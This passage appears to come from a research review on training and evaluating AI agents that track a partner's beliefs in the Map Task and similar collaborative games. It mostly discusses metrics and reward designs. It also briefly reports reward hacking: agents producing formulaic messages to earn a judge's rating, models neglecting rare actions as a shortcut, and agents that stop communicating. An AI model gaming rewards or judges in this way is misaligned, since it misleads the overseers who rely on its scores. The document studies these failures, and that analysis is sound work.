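| 5 | The Guide asks which bridge she went to, and she says the stone one | Below the stone bridge | Below the stone bridge |

The model's belief is wrong after steps 2, 3 and 4, but the mistake after step 4 is the most serious. After steps 2 and 3, the Follower's messages fit either bridge, so even an excellent partner could be wrong, although a cautious one might have asked which bridge she meant. After step 4, the farm is evidence that she is in the wrong place. The Guide in the record realises this and asks about the bridge, but the model's belief does not change until the Follower states the answer.

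Most of the usual scores would miss the problem:

| Score | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Type of the Follower's next action | Probably nothing, because she draws and replies as she would at the right bridge |
| Wording of the next message | A small drop at step 4, if the model expects her to confirm that she sees the lake |
| The Guide's partner-intent label | Nothing at steps 2 and 3, because the Guide also thinks that she understood |
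| Accuracy of the finished route | Nothing, if the pair erase the wrong stretch and finish correctly |
| Paired questions about her position | A mismatch at steps 2, 3 and 4 |
| Number of steps between the first evidence and the corrected belief | A delay of one step |

Paired questions detect the false belief, and the delay measures how long the model kept it after it had a reason to revise it. Neither method would work if the model could see the drawing, because it could read the position from the canvas.

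An average score can hide a model's failure to detect misunderstandings. Suppose a session has 100 such questions and the Follower is at the wrong landmark for five of them. A program that always placed her where the Guide had sent her would be right 95% of the time but miss every misunderstanding. Researchers therefore need separate scores for the moments when the partners' beliefs differ.

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) report such scores for the original Map Task in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, using their earlier labels of what each speaker took a landmark's name to mean. For each of 13,077 mentions, models that read both text and images had to decide whether the Guide and the Follower currently had the same landmark in mind. The correct answer was yes for 72.1%. Most of the rest were mentions the listener had not yet identified, rather than outright misunderstandings.

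The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that did best in early trials. In each case, it was given the conversation from the start to the end of the current stretch of the route.

| What the model could see | Accuracy | Recall when the partners agreed | Recall when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Conversation and both maps | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
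| Conversation and the Guide's map | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Always answering yes | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Adding the maps raised accuracy by over 12 points but made the model worse at noticing when the partners did not have the same landmark in mind. The model did even worse at this with only the Guide's map, the only map a model acting as the Guide would have. Anyone judging by accuracy alone would choose that version, although it misses more than half of the cases in which a Guide should check.

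Written descriptions of the maps had nearly the same effect as pictures, but blank images made the model answer yes much less often. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treated a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the partners had agreed on it, and relied less on how the conversation unfolded. The earlier conversation also helped less when the model had the maps. The effect was clearest in this model and varied across the four others they tested. All of them were small, so larger models may not show it.

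Teams of language models can also reach a correct answer when their shared information is wrong. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) gave agents different pieces of evidence, some of it conflicting, and scored their shared information separately from their final answers. Ordinary collaboration averaged 64.7% on the final task, but 43.1% on reconstructing the shared state and 14.3% on verifying the evidence. An error that doesn't affect the current answer can remain in the team's shared information until a later question depends on it. In the Map Task, a Guide who is wrong about which bridge the Follower used might still give her correct compass directions until the route returned to the bridge.

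## Training on the process of collaboration

Two partners can draw the right route while one still has a false belief about the other, so rewarding only the finished route does little to teach a model to correct such beliefs. Chen and colleagues suggest that ALMANAC can supply the process-level supervision that current training lacks.

In the Map Task, outcome supervision would reward the finished map. If $\tau$ is everything that happens in a session and $R(\tau)$ is the accuracy of the final route, training tries to raise the average reward

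$$J_{\text{outcome}} = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$$

Suppose a session of 120 actions ends with an accuracy of 0.90. All 120 actions share the credit for that score, including a line that the Follower drew on the wrong side of the pyramid and later erased. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) describes this kind of final score as a coarse and sparse signal for tasks with many steps. Working out which steps deserve the credit is the credit assignment problem.

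Supervised training on a human record avoids that problem by giving the model a target at every step. The loss to be reduced is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\ln p(a_t \mid h_t) + \lambda \ln p(m_t \mid h_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the person took, $m_t$ is the mental-state label they gave that action, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the labels. The model learns from every step, but it learns to copy the people in the record whether or not they were doing well.

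A third option is to let the agent act and reward each step as well as the result:

$$J_{\text{step}} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) + w\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

The step reward $r_t$ might be 1 for a question that exposes the misplaced bridge and 0 for a line in the wrong place. The weight $w$ sets how much the step rewards count relative to the reward for the result. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), researchers typically give step rewards at the end of each round and the reward for the result at the end of the task.

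ALMANAC's labels can be used directly in the supervised loss, but they aren't step rewards, because they describe actions without grading them. A participant may choose "repairing a mistake" whether or not the repair worked, and "on the same page" when the two partners have different bridges in mind. To use the labels as rewards, someone would first have to decide which labelled steps were good.

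*DeltaTTG* (2026) sorts existing methods of process supervision into two groups. Some score steps directly, using human annotators, language-model judges or programs that check the work. Others divide the credit for the final result among the steps. *DeltaTTG* takes the second approach. It uses a separate model to estimate how much work remains, and credits each step based on how the estimate changes. In the Map Task, a question about the bridge could earn credit this way without anyone labelling it.

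Human labels are expensive. ALMANAC's gift cards alone cost about 42 cents per labelled action. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between the fidelity of human labels and the scale of automated ones. A common automated method restarts a task from the same step many times and estimates the step's value from how the attempts end. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls this method unreliable, and infeasible in long, complex tasks. The method is even harder to use with human partners, because they can't forget a conversation and resume it from the middle.

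### Giving the model the labels

Researchers can give a model a mental-state label as a hint before it predicts an action, train the model to produce the label, or withhold the label and test whether the model can produce it. Success at one of these tasks doesn't necessarily mean the model will succeed at the others.

Chen and colleagues tested all four prompted models with the labels as an input. The table shows accuracy on the Follower's type of action. The number before the slash is accuracy with the live view, and the number after it is accuracy without. In the "own labels" version, the model first predicts the person's mental state and then uses that prediction to choose an action.

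| Model | History only | Reasoning first | Own labels | True labels | Reasoning and true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.53 | 0.51 / 0.55 | 0.56 / 0.59 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.48 |

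True labels raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 2 points in each condition. If Followers sent half of the messages, that is about five more correct answers per condition. Across the eight comparisons in the table, true labels raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points. Having the model reason before answering raised accuracy by 2.0 points without any labels, so much of the labels' benefit might come from making the model think longer.

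The last column helps to separate the two explanations. Among the versions that already reasoned first, adding true labels raised accuracy by 2 points on average, with increases in seven of eight comparisons and decreases in none. This suggests that the labels contain some useful information, though the differences are small and all come from the same six sessions.

Claude's results with the live view are harder to explain. It scored 0.60 with labels it had predicted itself, 0.56 with plain reasoning and 0.51 with the true labels. Its own labels should add no information about the person, because it predicted them from the same history. Predicting them may have helped Claude organise its reasoning. It may also have led Claude to choose common actions more often, which would explain why its average recall over action types was lower than with plain reasoning (0.39 against 0.43). This pattern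 is clearer for Qwen with the live view, where its own labels raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.50 but cut recall from 0.34 to 0.27, close to the 0.25 that a constant answer would get.

Another possibility is that the predicted labels revealed part of the answer. Chen and colleagues say the model predicts the labels from the interaction history, but their published label-prediction prompt also includes the action being explained. If they reused that prompt unchanged, the labels could contain information about that action. There is some reason to check, because predicted labels raised the similarity between GPT-5.5's messages and the Guides' real ones from 0.24 to 0.31 with the live view and from 0.33 to 0.39 without it, while true labels changed it by at most 0.01. The increase may instead have a harmless explanation, since the model also wrote a rationale along with its labels and could have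 used it as a draft of the message.

The true labels could reveal the action too. Chen and colleagues describe the input as the participant's "annotated mental model before the target action", which could mean the label for the previous action or for the target action itself. Using the target action's label would be a serious problem because participants chose each label while looking at what they had done. For example, "Repairing a mistake" strongly suggests erasing or undoing. The modest gains suggest either that the models received the previous action's label or that they made little use of a strong hint. Researchers could measure how much the labels reveal by finding the most common action for each label in the training sessions and using only that to predict actions in the test sessions.

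The labels did not help with everything. Chen and colleagues write that the labels raised the similarity of GPT-5.5's Follower messages from 0.17 to 0.38, but both scores were measured with labels, in different canvas conditions. Adding labels lowered the similarity from 0.32 to 0.17 with the live view and raised it from 0.36 to 0.38 without it.

An agent working with a person has no true labels, so it can ask its partner or make its own prediction. In the household experiment, though, requiring a prediction before every action lowered success.

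### Training the model to produce the labels

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller Qwen models on the 19 training sessions. The table compares the results with the best score by any prompted model in each condition.

| Role and label | Trained 4B model | Trained 30B model | Best prompted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower: team goal | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
| Follower: partner intent | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
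| Follower: self-reasoning | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| Guide: team goal | 0.37 / 0.51 | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Guide: partner intent | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.45 |
| Guide: self-reasoning | 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.32 |

The model with 4 billion parameters beat every prompted model on all three Follower labels. For Guides, neither trained model beat the best prompted score by more than 0.02. Chen and colleagues don't report scores for the two models before training, so readers can't tell from the table how much either one improved.

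The larger model's poor result on team goals has several possible explanations. Its full name, Qwen3-30B-A3B, indicates that it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Both models also trained with the same learning rate and for three passes over the data, settings that may have suited one better than the other. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed, so repeating the training might give a different gap between the models.

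The smaller model's high scores may come partly from copying the person's earlier labels, which are in the prompt. Its written rationales support this explanation. With the live view, their word overlap (ROUGE-L) with the Followers' own spoken rationales was 0.68, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the prompted models. An overlap this high probably means that people kept using the same phrases and the model learned to reuse them. For Guides, the overlap was only 0.18, so any copying did not produce a close match.

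The result is also less impressive when the two roles are combined. Assuming Followers sent half of the messages, the 4B model's overall accuracy on partner intent with the live view was about 0.70, just below the constant answer's 0.71. Without the view, the model scored 0.74, above the constant answer's 0.60.

The 4B model scored 5 to 20 points higher than GPT-5.5 on Follower labels but was no better at predicting the type of Follower action. Its accuracy on actions was 0.56 with the live view and 0.54 without it, compared with 0.56 and 0.59 for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues see these results as evidence that training on ALMANAC can close the gap with larger models. The results can't show whether learning the labels helped, because the team didn't compare models trained with and without the labels. They mention eight training runs, which suggests that they trained separate models for actions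 and labels.

They also did not have the fine-tuned models work with a partner. The results show that a small model can learn to give the answers Followers gave, but they do not show that it would make a better Guide or Follower.

### Reasons without a reward of their own

A training method may also ask for a reason without checking whether it is any good. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict what online shoppers would do next, using the simpler version of the *OPeRA* data. The model writes a rationale, then an action. Its reward for a predicted action $\hat{a}$ is

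$$R = w(\hat{a})\,R_{\text{action}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{action}}$ is 1 only if the model gets every detail right, such as the type of action and the exact button. $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards output in the required form. The weight $w$ is 2,000 for typing the right text and 1,000 for most kinds of click, but 1 for clicking on reviews or leaving the site. The formula does not score the rationale, so the right click gets the same reward whether the reason given for it is good or poor.

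The table shows how often the model predicted the whole action correctly. In the version without rationales, the researchers removed them from both the history and the model's output.

| Training | With rationales | Without rationales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.32% | 4.10% |
| Rewards only | 24.72% | 12.64% |
| Imitation only | 35.14% | 32.04% |
| Imitation, then rewards | 39.58% | 34.15% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that rationales help the model connect the page to the action. However, only 207 rationales for the 5,856 actions came from real shoppers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the rest, as in the larger shopping study. When a session was too long for the model, the researchers cut the earliest web pages but kept the actions and rationales, so removing the rationales may have removed the only remaining description of those pages. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping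 the rationales in the history but stopping the model from writing new ones.

Training with rewards alone also led the model to take a shortcut by neglecting rarer actions. In the 902 test actions, shoppers typed something 76 times and left 40 times, but the model predicted typing only four times and never predicted leaving. It named the right type of action 82% of the time, less than the 87% it would have scored by always answering "click". The large reward for typing made little difference, probably because the model almost never predicted the right text and so rarely received the reward. Training the model to imitate shoppers first largely fixed this, because it then started reward training with some tendency to try the rarer actions.

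*Shop-R1* (2025) uses separate training objectives for the rationale and the action. Its exact-match accuracy was 27.72%, compared with 16.76% for imitation alone. The improvement supports its combination of rewards but doesn't show that the rationales caused the right actions.

A model's actions may not depend on the rationales it writes, however fluent they are. In ALMANAC's standard prompt, the model writes its rationale after the action, so the rationale can't have influenced the action. Even when the rationale comes first, a model may choose the action from patterns in the history and write a plausible explanation that doesn't affect the choice. Researchers can test this by editing the rationale. Suppose a model playing the Follower writes that both bridges are in the same place and then draws the turn. If researchers change the rationale to say that the Follower's bridge is on the far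 side of the map, a model that uses its rationales should become more likely to ask a question.

### Rewarding a reply for what comes after it

The training in *Customer-R1* compares predictions with a fixed record. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded a model's replies according to how the rest of a conversation might go. For a reply $m$ after history $h$, the reward is

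$$\text{MR}(m \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f)\right]$$

Here $f$ is a possible continuation that the model generates with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. $R^*$ scores the whole conversation as task success plus a language-model judge's rating of qualities such as engagement, minus a penalty for length. To limit computation, the researchers looked only a few turns ahead.

An invented Map Task example shows why this can favour asking a question. A Guide suspects that the Follower is at the wrong bridge. If the Guide sends the next instruction anyway, half of the simulated continuations score 0.90 and half score 0.40, for an average of 0.65. If the Guide asks which bridge the Follower reached, every continuation scores 0.90 minus 0.05 for the extra messages. The question therefore scores 0.85, although it adds nothing to the route by itself.

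Wu and colleagues report a similar case in programming. A user asked for code to split a text file into words. The untrained model assumed that the user also wanted to remove common words, while the trained model replied with a question about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the untrained model's reply, but the question received a much higher reward when the scoring covered the next two or three turns.

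The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, for writing, programming and mathematics. This table compares the untrained model, the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, and the version trained with simulated conversations that were continually updated.

| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
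| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity in writing, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Task success improves modestly in absolute terms. The interactivity score rises much more, but a language-model judge assigned it, and the training reward included a similar judge's rating. A model can learn to earn high ratings from such a judge without becoming equally useful to people.

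Wu and colleagues therefore took the version of the model trained on programming and gave it a task it had not trained for, answering questions about a text, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it also asked on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. Training made it ask more overall, but the gap between the two rates also grew, from 7 points to 25. The model had therefore learned something about when to ask that carried over to a new task.

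In a further test, 201 people wrote documents with one of the three versions. Those who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those with the untrained one. People took longest with the prompted version, and one complained that it kept asking the same questions. One person who used the trained version had a similar complaint, that it asked for information they had already given. Participants rated the quality of their own documents, so the study is better evidence about their experience than about the writing. But it shows that training with a simulated user can improve work with real ones.

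### Separate rewards for speed and manner

*CollabBench* (2026), from East China Normal University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Tencent, rewards an agent for both the result and the individual steps in two games where it shares a task with a partner, a household task and a version of Overcooked. DeepSeek-V3.1 plays partners with different personalities, such as an anxious one who hesitates and sends many messages.

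The reward for the result depends on speed or score. In the household game, an agent that finishes in $n$ steps receives

$$R_e = e^{-0.025\,\max(0,\,n-40)}$$

The agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing within 40 steps and 0.37 for finishing in 80. At each step, it also gets 0.01 for sending a message and loses 0.1 for an invalid action. A language-model judge adds as much as 0.25 for how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agent's reasoning, message and action are. Training compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones, scoring whole attempts by their results and single steps by their step rewards.

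After this training, the number of steps a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed fell from 85 to 72 in one of the two household roles and from 90 to 64 in the other. GPT-5.2 needed 67 steps in the first role and 63 in the second. The trained model's helpfulness rose from 1.2 to 1.4 out of 5 in the first role and from 1.0 to 1.5 in the second, well below GPT-5.2's 2.7 in both.

The effect of the step rewards is clearest in a version trained without the part that scores the agent's manner. It also became much faster, but it gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. This can work in a household where either partner can find and carry objects, but it would fail in the Map Task, where the Follower needs the Guide to describe the route. Whether outcome rewards are enough to teach communication therefore depends partly on how much the partners need each other.

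Fifteen people then played the household game with all three versions. Both trained versions finished in significantly fewer steps than the untrained one. People rated the fully trained agent much higher for helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy, and described the version without the step rewards as efficient but cold. The step rewards improved how people felt about the agent but did not clearly improve the team's result. With only 15 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect on the result.

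The automated scores are weaker evidence than these ratings. They cover the same three qualities as the training reward, and DeepSeek-V3.1 both played the partner and judged the agent's manner. In the cooking game, the researchers used the same five kitchens for training and testing. In the household game, they kept ten test scenarios out of training, but they made the training partners by slightly altering profiles from the test pool, then left those profiles out of the evaluation. The researchers also acknowledge that agents can produce formulaic messages with little information, and that resisting this kind of reward hacking remains an open problem.

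### Keeping the test separate from the training

A model that is only prompted to predict ALMANAC's labels has to infer what people would report from what it already knows. A model trained on those labels could get the same score by learning how these participants used the questionnaire. For example, they chose "understood; on the same page" for most actions, and a model can learn to predict that answer without learning to notice when it is false. Where the labels misreport what participants thought, a trained model can learn the errors, and reproducing them raises its score.

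Chen and colleagues kept whole sessions out of training, so a model is not trained on other actions by the test participants. But they chose test sessions that resembled the training ones, and their paper shows only one pair of maps. If every pair of participants used these maps, a model could learn the route and the misplaced landmark from the training sessions. It could then predict a question about the bridge because earlier Followers had asked one there, without inferring what this Follower believes. Preventing this would require testing on new maps with a different landmark out of place, not just on new participants.

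After training a model on the Map Task, researchers could test whether it can follow a partner's beliefs in a different task, such as a block-building game. *CollabLLM* ran a similar test when it checked whether its programming model could recognise ambiguous questions. Researchers could also keep the map but change the question, for instance by asking where the Follower thinks the bridge is instead of whether she understood. If training improved only the answers to the original questionnaire, the model probably learned to answer that questionnaire rather than to track a partner.

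Success on a new task would not show that the model uses what it has learned when it acts. A live trial could test this by comparing four copies of the same model. The first would get no extra training, the second would train on actions alone, the third on actions with true labels, and the fourth on actions with labels shuffled between moments. Comparing the last two would help show whether any benefit comes from the labels' content or just from practice at producing them. Each copy would then act as the Guide for new people on new maps. Researchers could measure the accuracy of the route, the number of messages, and how long misunderstandings last.

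Such a trial would need more sessions than ALMANAC has. Route accuracy among ALMANAC's human pairs had a standard deviation of 0.12. If the new pairs varied as much, the trial would need about 23 sessions with each of the two copies to detect a difference of 0.10 between them, and about 90 with each to detect a difference of 0.05. These estimates assume an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.
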